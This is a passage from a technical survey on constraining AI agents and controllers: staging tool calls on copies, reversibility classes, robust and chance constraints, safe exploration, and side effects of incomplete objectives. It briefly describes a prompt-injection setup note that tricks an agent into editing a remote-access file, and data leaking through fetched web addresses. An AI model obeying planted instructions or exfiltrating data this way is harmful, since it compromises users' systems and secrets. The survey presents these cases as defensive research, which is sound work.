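5. Let the agent continue, reading from the copy so that its earlier changes appear to be in place.
6. When the agent finishes, compare all the changes and pending messages with all the limits.
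7. If every limit holds, apply the changes to the real records and release the messages. Otherwise, discard everything or ask a person to decide.

The last step resembles the safety filter in the server hall, except that the program usually has to accept or reject a proposal as a whole. But it needs neither an effects matrix nor a simulator of the kind used to train fallback policies like ReGuard, because it observes what each command does to the copy.

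Checking the whole task also differs from checking each call. If $e_t$ is the list of changes that call $t$ makes to the monitored variables, a check on single calls requires

$$e_t \le h \ \text{ for every } t$$

while a check on the whole task requires

$$\sum_t e_t \le h$$

Suppose an agent may delete up to 20 files and runs three commands that delete 15 each. Each command passes a check on its own deletions, but together they delete 45 files and fail a check on the total.

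The first check can also reject a harmless task. Suppose an agent has to move \$500 from the travel budget to the equipment budget without changing the total. Its first call takes \$500 out of the travel budget, which leaves the total \$500 short, so a check on single calls would stop it there. Over the whole task, the changes of −\$500 and +\$500 cancel out, just as a large cut in chiller power balanced the effect of a faster pump in the server hall.

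Staging suits records much better than machinery. The intermediate shortfall in the budget is harmless because it exists only in the copy, and nobody ever works with the incomplete version. A cooling agent acts on the hall directly, so if it overheats the hall at noon, cooling it again by one o'clock does not help servers that have already failed.

### Tracing what a message was made from

Some combinations of calls break a limit that has nothing to do with totals. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe an agent that investigates a service failure. It reads the logs, which happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the fault and prepares a Slack message to the engineers on call. Reading logs is necessary and notifying the team is expected, so each call is reasonable. The danger lies in the path from the logs through the summary to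 the message:

$$\text{log with key} \to \text{summary} \to \text{message}$$

The message could reveal something derived from the key without containing the key itself, so a scan of the outgoing text might find nothing. Chen and colleagues make the general point that a checking program must give the same verdict on any two runs that look identical to it. A program that examines only the final message cannot distinguish a run that used the secret log from one that produced the same words from public information, so it will either block the harmless message or release the harmful one.

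Cordon is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It makes file changes on a copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It also labels each result and records the connection when the agent uses one result to produce another. At the end of the task, it checks the changes, the pending messages and the connections it recorded. It applies the permissions in force then, so it can stop a message if the user has withdrawn permission since the agent wrote it.

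Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, such as changing a sensitive file or deleting many files. All runs used one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Protection | Stopped in advance | Noticed afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Checks modelled on existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In one of these workflows, a setup note included an instruction to run a helper command that looked routine but also added text to a file controlling remote access to the computer. A check on the command's name would have allowed it. Cordon ran the command on the copy, found the change to the sensitive file and blocked it.

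The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because all 45 workflows were harmful, so a program that blocked everything would have scored just as well. The researchers also built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon is meant to catch. The evidence that Cordon lets ordinary work through comes from parts of two standard benchmarks. The agent solved 90.0% of the tasks on one benchmark with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and it solved all the tasks on the other either way. Nobody has yet reported an independent test.

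The average workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when a person approved every risky step. It took 23.6 seconds when the person rejected those steps, because the run ended early. Excluding the wait for approval, Cordon's processing accounted for 22–23% of the running time. The agents used 24–28% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and this saving more than offset the overhead. The saving came mainly from cutting harmful runs short, so ordinary tasks are unlikely to benefit as much.

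In 15 trials on five deliberately botched tasks, Cordon discarded the failed step and restored the files completely, taking a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Programmers often undo changes with Git, a version-control system, but its basic restore command left a median of 73 differences because it ignores files that Git was not tracking. A more thorough Git clean-up removed those files but did not restore altered file permissions, and the task could continue in 12 of the 15 trials.

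These guarantees cover only tools whose effects Cordon can observe. If a plug-in changes an outside service without reporting the change, Cordon can block the plug-in or record that the change may be permanent. Making the copy also takes longer as the agent's workspace grows.

### Checking in smaller steps

If an agent's work is checked only at the end of a long task, one bad step may force it to discard everything. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) divide the task into short cycles instead. In each cycle, their agent gathers information, runs some code and checks the result. If the result passes, the agent keeps it and goes on to the next cycle. If it fails, the agent discards the changes, removes the failed attempt from its memory and tries again, up to twice.

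The idea comes from databases, where a transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. A bank transfer, for example, should never take money from one account without adding it to the other. Database designers expect four properties of a transaction, known by the initials ACID:

- *atomicity*: all of its changes take effect or none does;
- *consistency*: the result obeys the database's rules;
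- *isolation*: transactions that run at the same time do not corrupt one another;
- *durability*: finished changes survive a crash.

A database can check its rules exactly, but whether an agent chose the right way to analyse some data is a matter of judgement. Sun and colleagues combine error messages, a language model's review and a measure of confidence. For a passage of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the confidence is

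$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\Big)$$

Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 therefore have a confidence of 0.6. A small language model calculates the confidence of important parts of the code twice, with and without the information the agent gathered. If the information changes the confidence only slightly, the agent probably didn't base the code on it, and the cycle has to run again.

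The researchers compared their agent with Claude Code, a widely used programming agent, on 104 data-analysis tasks. Both agents ran on the same language models.

| Language model | Agent | Score | Code steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Code | 64.0 | 9.4 | \$0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | With transactions | 74.6 | 22.8 | \$0.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 74.2 | 8.8 | \$0.12 |
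| GLM-5.2 | With transactions | 77.4 | 22.5 | \$0.61 |

The gain was much larger with the weaker model. With GLM-5.2, the score rose by about 3 points and the cost increased fivefold. On one group of tasks, the researchers also left failed attempts in the agent's files and memory, and the score fell from 90.0 to 78.3. Discarding failed work therefore seems to help an agent do its task, besides limiting damage.

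None of these scores measures side effects, so an agent could analyse the data correctly, delete an unrelated file and lose no points. Checking after each short cycle also has some of the same weakness as checking single calls, since three cycles could each delete 15 files and pass. A designer could combine the two approaches by checking the quality of the work after each cycle and the total changes before anything leaves the copy.

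### Changes that cannot be undone

Whether to hold back a tool call depends on whether a mistake could be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give each tool call one of five reversibility classes, a simpler approach than relative reachability. They applied the scheme to 536 real tools.

| Class | Typical call | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reads without changing anything | 333 |
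| R1 | Makes a change that the agent can reverse exactly | 31 |
| R2 | Makes a change that can be put right apart from a small, acceptable difference | 18 |
| R3 | Destroys something inside a closed system | 39 |
| R4 | Sends information to outsiders, or has unknown effects | 115 |

An agent can exactly reverse a change only if somebody saved the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to restore it without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A backup therefore cannot reverse a leak, because people who have read a public post or an email will still know what it said after the sender deletes it from the server.

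The same tool can belong to different classes depending on how the agent uses it. For example, a database command is R0 if it only looks something up, but not if it deletes a table. The system treats unrecognised calls as R4. By default, it asks a person to approve every call in classes R2 to R4. A designer can move some edits of private files into R1 by backing up the file first, but the system must confirm the backup before the call can go ahead as R1.

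The classes are still a matter of opinion. Waghmare and Sufi prepared the labels with help from AI systems and describe them as drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were higher. Many of the disagreements were about whether an outsider might see a change, or who had the authority to reverse it.

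An agent can also leak information through a series of calls that each look harmless. So once the agent has read any data in a session, the system classifies every call that could send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. Waghmare and Sufi applied this rule to recordings of an early-2025 model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The recordings included 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful call. The rule would have required approval in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. The 11 extra cases all involved fetching web pages, which can leak data through the web address.

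Across 1,209 harmless runs, the session rule would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. That is about 1.6 requests per run under either rule, which may be too many for people to consider carefully. The recordings cannot show how often a person would have refused.

### Compensation and later changes

Compensation means taking a second action to make up for the first, such as refunding a mistaken charge or sending a correction after a wrong email. Databases have used it since the 1980s for operations that run too long to hold back. Compensation rarely restores the earlier state. A refund returns the money, but the customer may already have missed a payment because of the charge. The second action also has side effects. Cancelling a meeting the agent booked by mistake may notify everyone invited, so the cancellation needs the same check as any other action.

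Restoring the original state can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then added to it. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the other person's work. A method that merged the two versions kept the later work when it was in a separate paragraph, and stopped without merging if the edits overlapped. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted a row that someone had since added to the table.

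The error comes from using the starting state as the baseline. An undo should instead aim for the inaction baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing, because it includes everyone else's later work. A program that applies staged changes also needs to allow for edits somebody may have made to the real file while the agent was working on its copy.

A sent email cannot be recalled, so staging has to stop just before the program sends it. If the email is the last step, the program can hold it in the outbox, check the whole task and then release it. But an agent that has to ask a supplier for a price before placing an order cannot finish the task on a copy, because the copy contains no supplier to reply. The program has to check everything the agent has done so far, release the question, and start a new transaction when the reply arrives. It can then undo the order while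 the order is still pending, but it cannot take back the question. Designers can limit the damage by putting reversible steps first.

A crash while a message is being sent can leave it unclear whether the message went out. Cordon resends it only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves a person to find out whether the message arrived.

Few agent systems can undo their actions. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next, and found far more research on storing and retrieving that information than on repairing it. They call rollback "the rarest capability". These agents need rollback for their memories as well as for the records they change. If a program discards an unsent email but the agent's notes still list it as sent, the agent may wait for a reply to an email nobody received.

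## When the model of the effects has errors

A cooling agent cannot try a command on a copy of the hall, so it has to rely on its effects matrix, whose entries are estimates in a real plant. In the decoupling example, the pump's true effect was 1.3 instead of 1, so the safety filter's answer $(1, 1.5)$ raised the pressure by 0.95, which exceeded the headroom of 0.5.

If the engineers know that the pump's effect lies somewhere between 0.7 and 1.3, the filter can require the pressure limit to hold for every value in that range. For an action that speeds up the pump, the worst value is 1.3, so the requirement becomes

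$$-a_1 + 1.3\,a_2 \le 0.5$$

The closest action to the proposal $(2, 2)$ is now about $(1, 1.15)$. It raises the pressure by just under 0.5 if the effect is 1.3, and by 0.15 if the effect is 1. This protection requires a larger correction, of length 1.31 instead of 1.12. If the original estimate was right, most of the pressure headroom also goes unused.

The same idea works for the whole matrix. If each entry $E_{ij}$ may be wrong by up to $D_{ij}$, the robust limits are

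$$\sum_j E_{ij}\, a_j + \sum_j D_{ij}\, |a_j| \le h_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

The second sum is a safety margin that grows with the size of the commands, so small commands need little margin. A quadratic program can still find the closest action.

Overstating the uncertainty can also do harm. In the decoupling example, the minimum flow required $a_2$ to be at least 1.2, and the action $(1, 1.2)$ satisfied all three limits. A filter that plans for a pump effect of 1.3 allows $a_2$ to be at most 1.15, so it finds no acceptable action and has to use its fallback, even if the true effect is 1.

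### The chance that any limit breaks

Some errors have no firm bound. A sensor may be wrong by almost any amount, though large errors are rare, and planning for all of them would leave no action available. Designers then accept a small chance of breaking a limit. With several limits, they have to consider the chance that at least one breaks, which is never more than the sum of the separate chances:

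$$P(\text{any limit breaks}) \le \sum_i P(\text{limit } i \text{ breaks})$$

If ten variables each have a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation can be as high as 10%, the upper bound given by Boole's inequality. The chance is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%, if the violations are independent, and 1% if all ten always occur together.

Coupling can raise the chance of breaking at least one limit to the full sum of the individual chances. The filter's original answer, $(1, 1.5)$, puts temperature and pressure exactly at their limits. If the cut in chiller power is slightly larger than commanded, the hall overheats, and if it is slightly smaller, the pressure exceeds its limit. When errors in the two directions are equally likely, each limit has a 50% chance of being broken, and one of them is certain to be broken.

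Designers can keep the total chance at 1% by dividing that 1% among the variables. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the pressure prediction.

| Allowance for the pressure limit | Margin, in standard deviations | Usable part of a headroom of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, with no division | 2.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.1%, an equal share among ten | 3.09 | 0.19 |
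| 0.46%, a larger share | 2.60 | 0.24 |

The last row assumes that only temperature and pressure are near their limits. They are allowed a risk of 0.46% each, and the other eight variables 0.01% each. Those eight need a margin of 3.72 standard deviations, which doesn't restrict the agent if they are far enough from their limits. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) calls this risk allocation and credits the idea to Ono and Williams (2008). It treats risk as a limited resource and assigns more of it where it brings the most benefit.

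Calculating the best action and the best division of the risk together is often intractable, so designers usually divide the risk equally, according to *Event Constrained Programming* (2025). An equal division wastes most of the allowance when few limits are ever in danger or when some always fail together, as *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) points out for electricity grids. That paper uses a single safety margin setting for the whole grid and adjusts it, by repeatedly halving the search range, until the chance of any violation matches the target. Designers can also avoid dividing the risk by limiting the chance that the largest excess over any limit is above zero, which equals the chance that at least one limit is broken. A computer can estimate this chance by drawing many possible errors and counting the draws in which at least one limit is broken.

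The sum also covers every time step. Ten variables over 100 steps give 1,000 opportunities for a violation, so a 1% allowance for the whole run leaves 0.001% for each. The pressure margin is then 4.26 standard deviations, which leaves only 0.07 of the headroom. A margin that wide depends on how often extreme errors occur, and few plants have enough records to check that.

### Keeping several candidate models

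An agent can reduce the uncertainty by watching what its commands do. One method starts with several candidate models, chooses actions that are safe under all of them, and drops any model that the measurements contradict.

*Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a machine that gives patients an anaesthetic. The machine controls only the infusion rate, which affects both the depth of anaesthesia and the blood pressure. Too little of the drug leaves the patient insufficiently anaesthetised, and too much can lower the blood pressure dangerously. Patients vary widely in their response to the drug, and nobody knows a patient's response in advance.

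The candidates were blood-pressure models fitted to at-risk patients. For each model, Yousefi and colleagues calculated the set of states from which some infusion rate could keep every variable within its limits. They kept only the states common to all of these sets, and proved that a single controller is safe from any of those states, whichever model is correct. The proof allows the drug's effect to be stronger in one model than another, but requires the effect to have the same direction in all of them.

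During the infusion, the system drops a model if its prediction differs from the measured blood pressure by more than 17%, which was the largest error between any patient's measurements and the model fitted to that patient. The controller plans for the largest fall in blood pressure that any remaining model predicts. The simulations used nine patients, and anaesthesia counted as achieved once the depth index had stayed below 60 for more than 30 seconds.

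| What the safety system used | Largest fall in blood pressure allowed | Patients anaesthetised |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's own model | 30% or 40% | not all |
| The patient's own model | 50% | all |
| All candidate models | 50% | fewer than half |
| Candidates not yet contradicted | 50% | all |

Requiring the machine to be safe for every possible patient therefore prevented it from doing its job for most of them. Dropping the models that a patient's readings contradicted solved this without breaking the blood-pressure limit. In recordings from real patients, the first few minutes were enough to rule out the outlying models but not to identify the right one. The method also copes well with missing data, since a gap in the readings only leaves more models in place.

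The guarantee assumes that the patient's true model is among the candidates and that the measurement noise has a known bound. In the simulations, the first assumption held automatically because the simulated patients came from the same set as the candidates. Yousefi and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not be realistic in practice.

Ruling out candidate models can make the agent unsafe when the true effect is not among them. In the server hall, let the candidates for the pump's effect be 0.7, 1 and 1.3, and let the pressure sensor be wrong by at most 0.1. The agent starts with $(1, 1.15)$, which is safe for all three. Suppose the true effect is 1.1. The pressure rises by 0.265, which is safe, and the sensor measures a rise of 0.2. The candidates predicted changes of about −0.2, 0.15 and 0.5, so the agent keeps only the middle one. Given the same proposal and headroom again,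 it chooses $(1, 1.5)$, and the pressure rises by 0.65, which is unsafe.

Keeping a range instead of a list avoids this mistake. A reading of 0.2, give or take 0.1, means the pump's effect is between about 0.96 and 1.13. Planning for 1.13 gives $(1, 1.33)$, which is safe. But if the true effect is 1.6, outside the original range, the first action raises the pressure by 0.84. No candidate fits that reading, so the agent learns that its models are wrong only after it has broken the limit.

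### Acting only where the error bars allow

An agent can also learn the model from scratch, along with a measure of how far to trust it. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is small near situations the agent has tried and large elsewhere. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure to decide which policies an agent may run. A policy qualifies if its expected total cost stays within the limit $d$ under every model $f$ that fits inside the error bars:

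$$\max_{f} J_c(\pi, f) \le d$$

Suppose the hall's agent estimates the pump's effect as 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and sets its error bars at two standard deviations. It then has to plan for an effect of 1.3 and uses $(1, 1.15)$. If more data confirm the estimate and cut the standard deviation to 0.05, it plans for an effect of 1.1 and can use about $(1, 1.36)$.

ActSafe therefore begins by gathering information. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task and runs whichever qualifying policy leads through the situations where the model's predictions are most uncertain. As the error bars shrink, more policies qualify, including some that the agent could not have run safely at the start. After those episodes, it pursues the reward.

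The proof shows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every policy the agent runs keeps its expected cost within the limit, where the designer chooses $\delta$. The proof assumes that the plant responds smoothly to commands, that the noise is normally distributed, that the designer knows a bound on how complicated the plant's behaviour can be, and that the agent starts with at least one safe policy.

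In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe stayed within the safety limits while it explored. A version that planned with the model's average prediction and ignored its uncertainty broke the limits. Because it was more cautious, ActSafe earned a lower reward than the unsafe methods.

Harder tasks, in which a simulated robot navigated by camera, were too large for a Gaussian process, so As and colleagues trained several neural networks and used their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. The agent multiplied this disagreement by a hand-tuned weight and added it to the predicted cost. The agent broke the limits much less than earlier methods did, but the proof does not cover this version. Each agent also practised for 200,000 steps, 4% of the total, with no limits enforced. In another test, the agent practised in one simulator and then moved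 to a second with different motors and floor friction. Without the allowance for uncertainty, it was not always safe after the move.

### Checking a sample of whole models

Finding the worst of infinitely many plausible models is usually impossible, so ActSafe's experiments approximate it. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw a finite number of complete models from a Gaussian process. The agent may run a policy only if its expected cost stays below the limit by a margin in every sampled model.

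Their proof shows that with enough samples, at least one is probably very close to the real plant. A policy that is safe in every sample is then safe in that one, and the margin covers the remaining difference. If each sample has a probability of at least $p$ of being close, and the designer accepts a probability $\delta$ that none is, the number of samples has to be at least

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1 - p)}$$

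A sample has to be close in every number that describes the state, so $p$ falls quickly as more numbers are added. If the chance of being close is one half for each number and $\delta$ is 5%, a state with two numbers has $p = 0.25$ and needs 11 samples, while a state with ten has $p = 0.5^{10}$ and needs 3,067.

The margin is also hard to keep small, because it grows with the square of the episode's length. If the state is a single number, the episode lasts 100 steps and the cost is at most 1 per step, a margin of 5 requires the closest sample to match the real plant to within 1/2000 of the noise's standard deviation.

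In practice, far fewer samples were enough. With 30 samples, two ways of sampling the models produced no violations on the pendulum and cart tasks, and a third produced small violations on the cart task. Vignola and colleagues used one of the first two methods for their main experiments. It samples each step separately, and the theory does not cover it. Planning with the average model violated the limits on both tasks, as it had in the ActSafe experiments.

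They also tested the idea on a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind a row of tyres. The constraint limited the energy lost in collisions but allowed light contact. The car first learned from 25,000 recorded steps of a safe but slow policy, about seven minutes of driving. Over 75 further episodes, repeated three times, it improved on that policy and kept its average collision energy within the limit. A version that used only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions. The car used five neural networks, a number chosen by experience, so this result also has no proof.

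As with CSTRL, "safe" in these proofs describes a policy's average cost, not its cost in every episode. If $\delta$ is 5%, Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 90%, every policy run during learning has an acceptable expected cost.

Sampling whole models should let an operator enforce several limits without dividing the risk allowance $\delta$ among them, provided that the agent starts with a policy that is safe under all of them. The theorem covers one cost, but its argument should extend to several because a sample that predicts the whole state closely predicts both temperature and pressure well. Computation would still grow with the number of limits, and checking the Trane trials' 24 sensor limits in 30 models would give 720 requirements on every policy.

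If the assumptions fail, the error bars can be too narrow. Suppose the agent reports a standard deviation of 0.05 around an estimate of 1 when the pump's true effect is 1.3. It chooses $(1, 1.36)$, and the pressure rises by about 0.77. A valve that sticks and then jumps causes the same problem, because readings on one side of the jump give little information about the other side. Both proofs also assume that the plant never changes. As data accumulate, the agent rules out models and never reconsiders them, so if a heat exchanger fouls over the summer, the correct model for autumn may be one that it excluded in spring.

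### Adjusting caution after each violation

An agent can respond to such changes without knowing their cause if it adjusts its caution after every step, as in Calibrated Collective Oversight. Overman and Bayati took this method from *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), and the method can tune a safety filter as well as a penalty weight.

In the server hall, let $\lambda$ be the amount of pressure headroom that the filter may plan to use, starting at the full 0.5. The filter still uses the wrong estimate of 1 for the pump's effect. If it receives the proposal $(2, 2)$ and the same headrooms at every step, it outputs $(1, 1 + \lambda)$. The true change in pressure is then $0.3 + 1.3\lambda$, which is safe only if $\lambda$ is at most about 0.154.

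With a target of 5% and adjustments scaled by 0.1, each violation lowers $\lambda$ by 0.095 and each safe step raises it by 0.005. The first four actions break the limit, and $\lambda$ falls to 0.12. It then rises until it passes 0.154, which causes a violation and lowers it again. The hall settles into a cycle of 19 safe steps and one violation, a violation rate of exactly 5%. The violations also shrink, from 0.45 over the limit for the first to less than 0.002 over it for those in the cycle.

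The agent never learns that the pump's effect is 1.3. If fouling raises the effect further, violations become more frequent for a while and $\lambda$ falls to a new level. The proof doesn't require smoothness, bounded noise or a true model among the candidates. But the agent has to break the limit to learn that it should be more careful, and it keeps breaking the limit at the target rate. With a target of zero, the agent can never become less cautious, which is also the drawback of a cost limit of 0 in training.

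The guarantee does require that some setting be cautious enough to bring the losses down within a fixed number of steps. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024), which combines the rule with control barrier functions, states this condition. A heat wave that overheats the hall whatever the agent does would break this condition, and the violations would continue even as the setting kept falling. The agent also has to observe each violation promptly, and a drifting pressure sensor could hide violations that should make it more cautious.

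With several limits, the designer can use one setting for all or a separate setting for each. A single setting makes the agent more cautious about temperature whenever pressure exceeds its limit. Separate settings avoid this, but by Boole's inequality their target rates must add up to no more than the acceptable rate of violating at least one limit. With a joint target of 5%, ten variables would get 0.5% each. Each variable would then need 199 safe steps to regain the headroom lost in one violation, which takes more than 16 hours at five minutes a step.

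A long-run rate also doesn't determine when the violations happen. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) has the same limitation. It uses calibration data to decide how far an agent may depart from a safe policy, but it controls risk only on average over the situations the agent meets. An agent that breaks its limits at most 5% of the time over a year could still break them every hot afternoon and never in winter.

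## When effects or variables are missing from the model

Error bars protect an agent when engineers know that a number is uncertain, but not when everyone wrongly believes that an effect is zero or when the model leaves out a variable.

Suppose the pump's motor gives off heat, so each unit of extra pump speed warms the server hall by 0.2, but the effects matrix lists this effect as 0. The safety filter's output for the original proposal, $(1, 1.5)$, then warms the hall by 1.3 instead of the predicted 1 and breaks the temperature limit. The agent can detect the error by comparing the thermometer reading with its prediction. It can find a missing effect on any variable it measures in the same way, although it may break a limit first.

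Now suppose that the pump gives off no heat but draws one unit of water from a tank for each unit of extra speed. Nobody monitors the tank, so the matrix has no row for water. The action $(1, 1.5)$ changes temperature and pressure exactly as the model predicts, but it also takes 1.5 units of water. More data won't reveal the loss, because every reading matches the model. Once somebody thinks of water, the engineers can easily fix the model by adding the row $(0, 1)$. If at most 0.8 units can be taken from the tank, the filter then returns $(1, 0.8)$.

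Limits on other variables may protect the tank by accident. In the hall, the temperature and pressure limits together hold the pump command to 1.5, so the agent can draw at most 1.5 units of water. If engineers fit stronger pipes and raise the pressure headroom to 3, the filter returns $(1, 2)$ and the agent draws 2 units. The engineers would have good reason to think the change was safe, since the only limit they relaxed had ample margin.

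### Why optimisation makes an omission worse

An agent could leave an unlisted variable alone because it has no use for it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when the variable is useful. In their model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise that objective as far as possible.

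If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could still lower a missing attribute to increase one that the objective includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The system's objective contains only revenue and quality. With a lowest value of 0 for each attribute, it might go through these stages:

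| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility rose at first but eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes they put in the objective. A designer who saw only the initial rise would conclude that the objective worked.

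Their main theorem says when the loss has no bottom. Write $U(s)$ for the utility of state $s$ and $C(s) \le 0$ for the resource constraint. The condition is that for every level $u$, the set

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

is compact, which here means that no attribute can grow or shrink without end while utility stays at $u$ or above. If this holds, then for any incomplete objective and any level $u$, however low, optimisation eventually pushes utility down to $u$ or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary. Where it fails, they construct an incomplete objective that the robot can push to its maximum while utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

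Suppose that saving $x$ units of electricity in the hall uses $x^2$ units of water, and that a unit of each is worth the same. The net benefit is $x - x^2$, which is 0.25 when the agent saves half a unit, 0 when it saves 1 and −6 when it saves 3. An agent scored on electricity alone keeps saving it until the tank is empty. If saving each unit of electricity always used one unit of water, the net benefit would stay at 0 however much the agent saved, and the theorem's condition would fail.

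The theorem assumes that giving up any attribute frees resources for the others, but this isn't true of many omitted variables. For example, repainting the hall door saves no electricity, so an agent that controls cooling has no reason to do it. The model also assumes that the robot optimises forever, with no limit on how far it may go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by letting the objective refer to the whole state, which is the aim of side-effect penalties, or by replacing the objective at regular intervals. In the recommender example, a designer who changed the objective midway could have kept a utility of 20. But somebody has to notice that diversity is falling, which is hard if nobody measures it.

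Adding the missing variable to the reward can cause a different error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses objectives that give a small reward for something useful only as a step towards the real goal. In its main example, an agent that maximises its average reward stays at the intermediate step. Moving on would earn a large reward, but would also commit the agent to a very long spell elsewhere, which lowers the average. Similarly, a bonus for a full tank could teach a cooling agent to save water instead of cooling the servers adequately.

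### When the safety filter moves the hidden variable

A safety filter can disturb a variable that has no limit. Suppose the loop pressure is at its minimum and the agent proposes $(1, 0)$, which would lower the pressure by 1. The closest action that holds the pressure steady is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The filter speeds up the pump and draws half a unit of water that the agent did not propose to draw. If it makes this correction at every step, the tank will run dry while the pressure stays within its limits.

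Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, study this failure in filters based on control barrier functions. Their simplest example has three variables and one command $u$:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = u, \qquad \dot x_3 = 3x_1 + x_2 + a\,x_3$$

To keep $x_1$ from falling below zero, the filter enforces $x_1 \ge 0$ and $2x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$. Adding these gives $3x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, so the filtered command can push $x_3$ up but never down.

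If $a = -1$, that does no harm, because $x_3$ shrinks by itself. If $a = 1$, $x_3$ grows in proportion to its own size, and the filter blocks every command that could reverse the growth. Starting from 1, $x_3$ passes 22,000 within ten units of time. Without the filter, an ordinary controller stabilised the system in both cases. Choi and colleagues conclude that a designer must not use this filter when $a = 1$. They prove that in linear systems with one command, such a filter can guarantee that the remaining variables stay bounded only if those variables settle without being controlled.

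They found the same problem with a simulated cart that balances a pole. A plain filter kept the pole within 60° of upright, but the cart drifted away. They then designed a controller to steady the cart while obeying the filter's rule. The cart still drifted with a barrier rate of 2 but settled with a rate of 10, which let the controller adjust the pole quickly enough.

Giving the controller a second command can also solve the problem. In another version of the test, the controller could both push the cart and turn the pole at its joint. The plain filter corrected the pole by pushing the cart, so the cart built up momentum. When the researchers added a condition on the cart's position and speed, the pole reached its target of 55° without passing 60°, and the cart stopped drifting.

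These remedies help only with variables that engineers have modelled but not limited, because nobody can add a condition on a variable they have never thought of. The proofs also assume that commands can be arbitrarily large, while a real motor that reaches its maximum may be unable to steady the cart.

### Side effects discovered after deployment

Some omissions are discovered only when a system is in use. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives examples. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only after people in Asia began using the machines. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to hit obstacles stopped for seagulls that would not move. Engineers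 later had the cars edge forward to startle the birds.

The survey gives three reasons why designers miss such effects. Side effects are hard to foresee, the places where people use a system differ from the places where engineers tested it, and people disagree about what they mind. It classifies negative side effects by seven properties:

- how severe they are;
- whether anyone can reverse them;
- whether the agent can avoid them and still do its task;
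- how often they occur;
- whether they follow certainly or only sometimes from an action;
- whether the agent can observe them;
- whether they stop the agent from finishing its task.

An effect that stops the task is relatively easy to find, because people investigate the failure. An agent may also observe an effect without recognising it as unwanted. For example, a robot may detect the scratch it left on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. For the same reason, a water meter alone wouldn't make the cooling agent save water.

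### Learning a penalty while putting the task first

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, supply the missing judgement through feedback. The agent collects examples of harmful and harmless actions, trains a model to predict the penalty for actions it hasn't tried, and then plans again. It keeps the penalty separate from the task reward, and the task comes first. If $V(\pi)$ is the task reward of policy $\pi$, $V^*$ is the best possible reward and $N(\pi)$ is the expected penalty, the aim is

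$$\min_\pi N(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\pi) \ge V^* - \delta$$

The slack $\delta$ is how much task reward people will give up to reduce side effects. A constrained Markov decision process caps side effects and then maximises reward. This method instead sets a minimum reward and then minimises side effects, which can be as large as needed to reach that minimum.

Suppose the cooling agent has learned to predict its use of water and has three plans:

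| Plan | Electricity saved | Water drawn | Slack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
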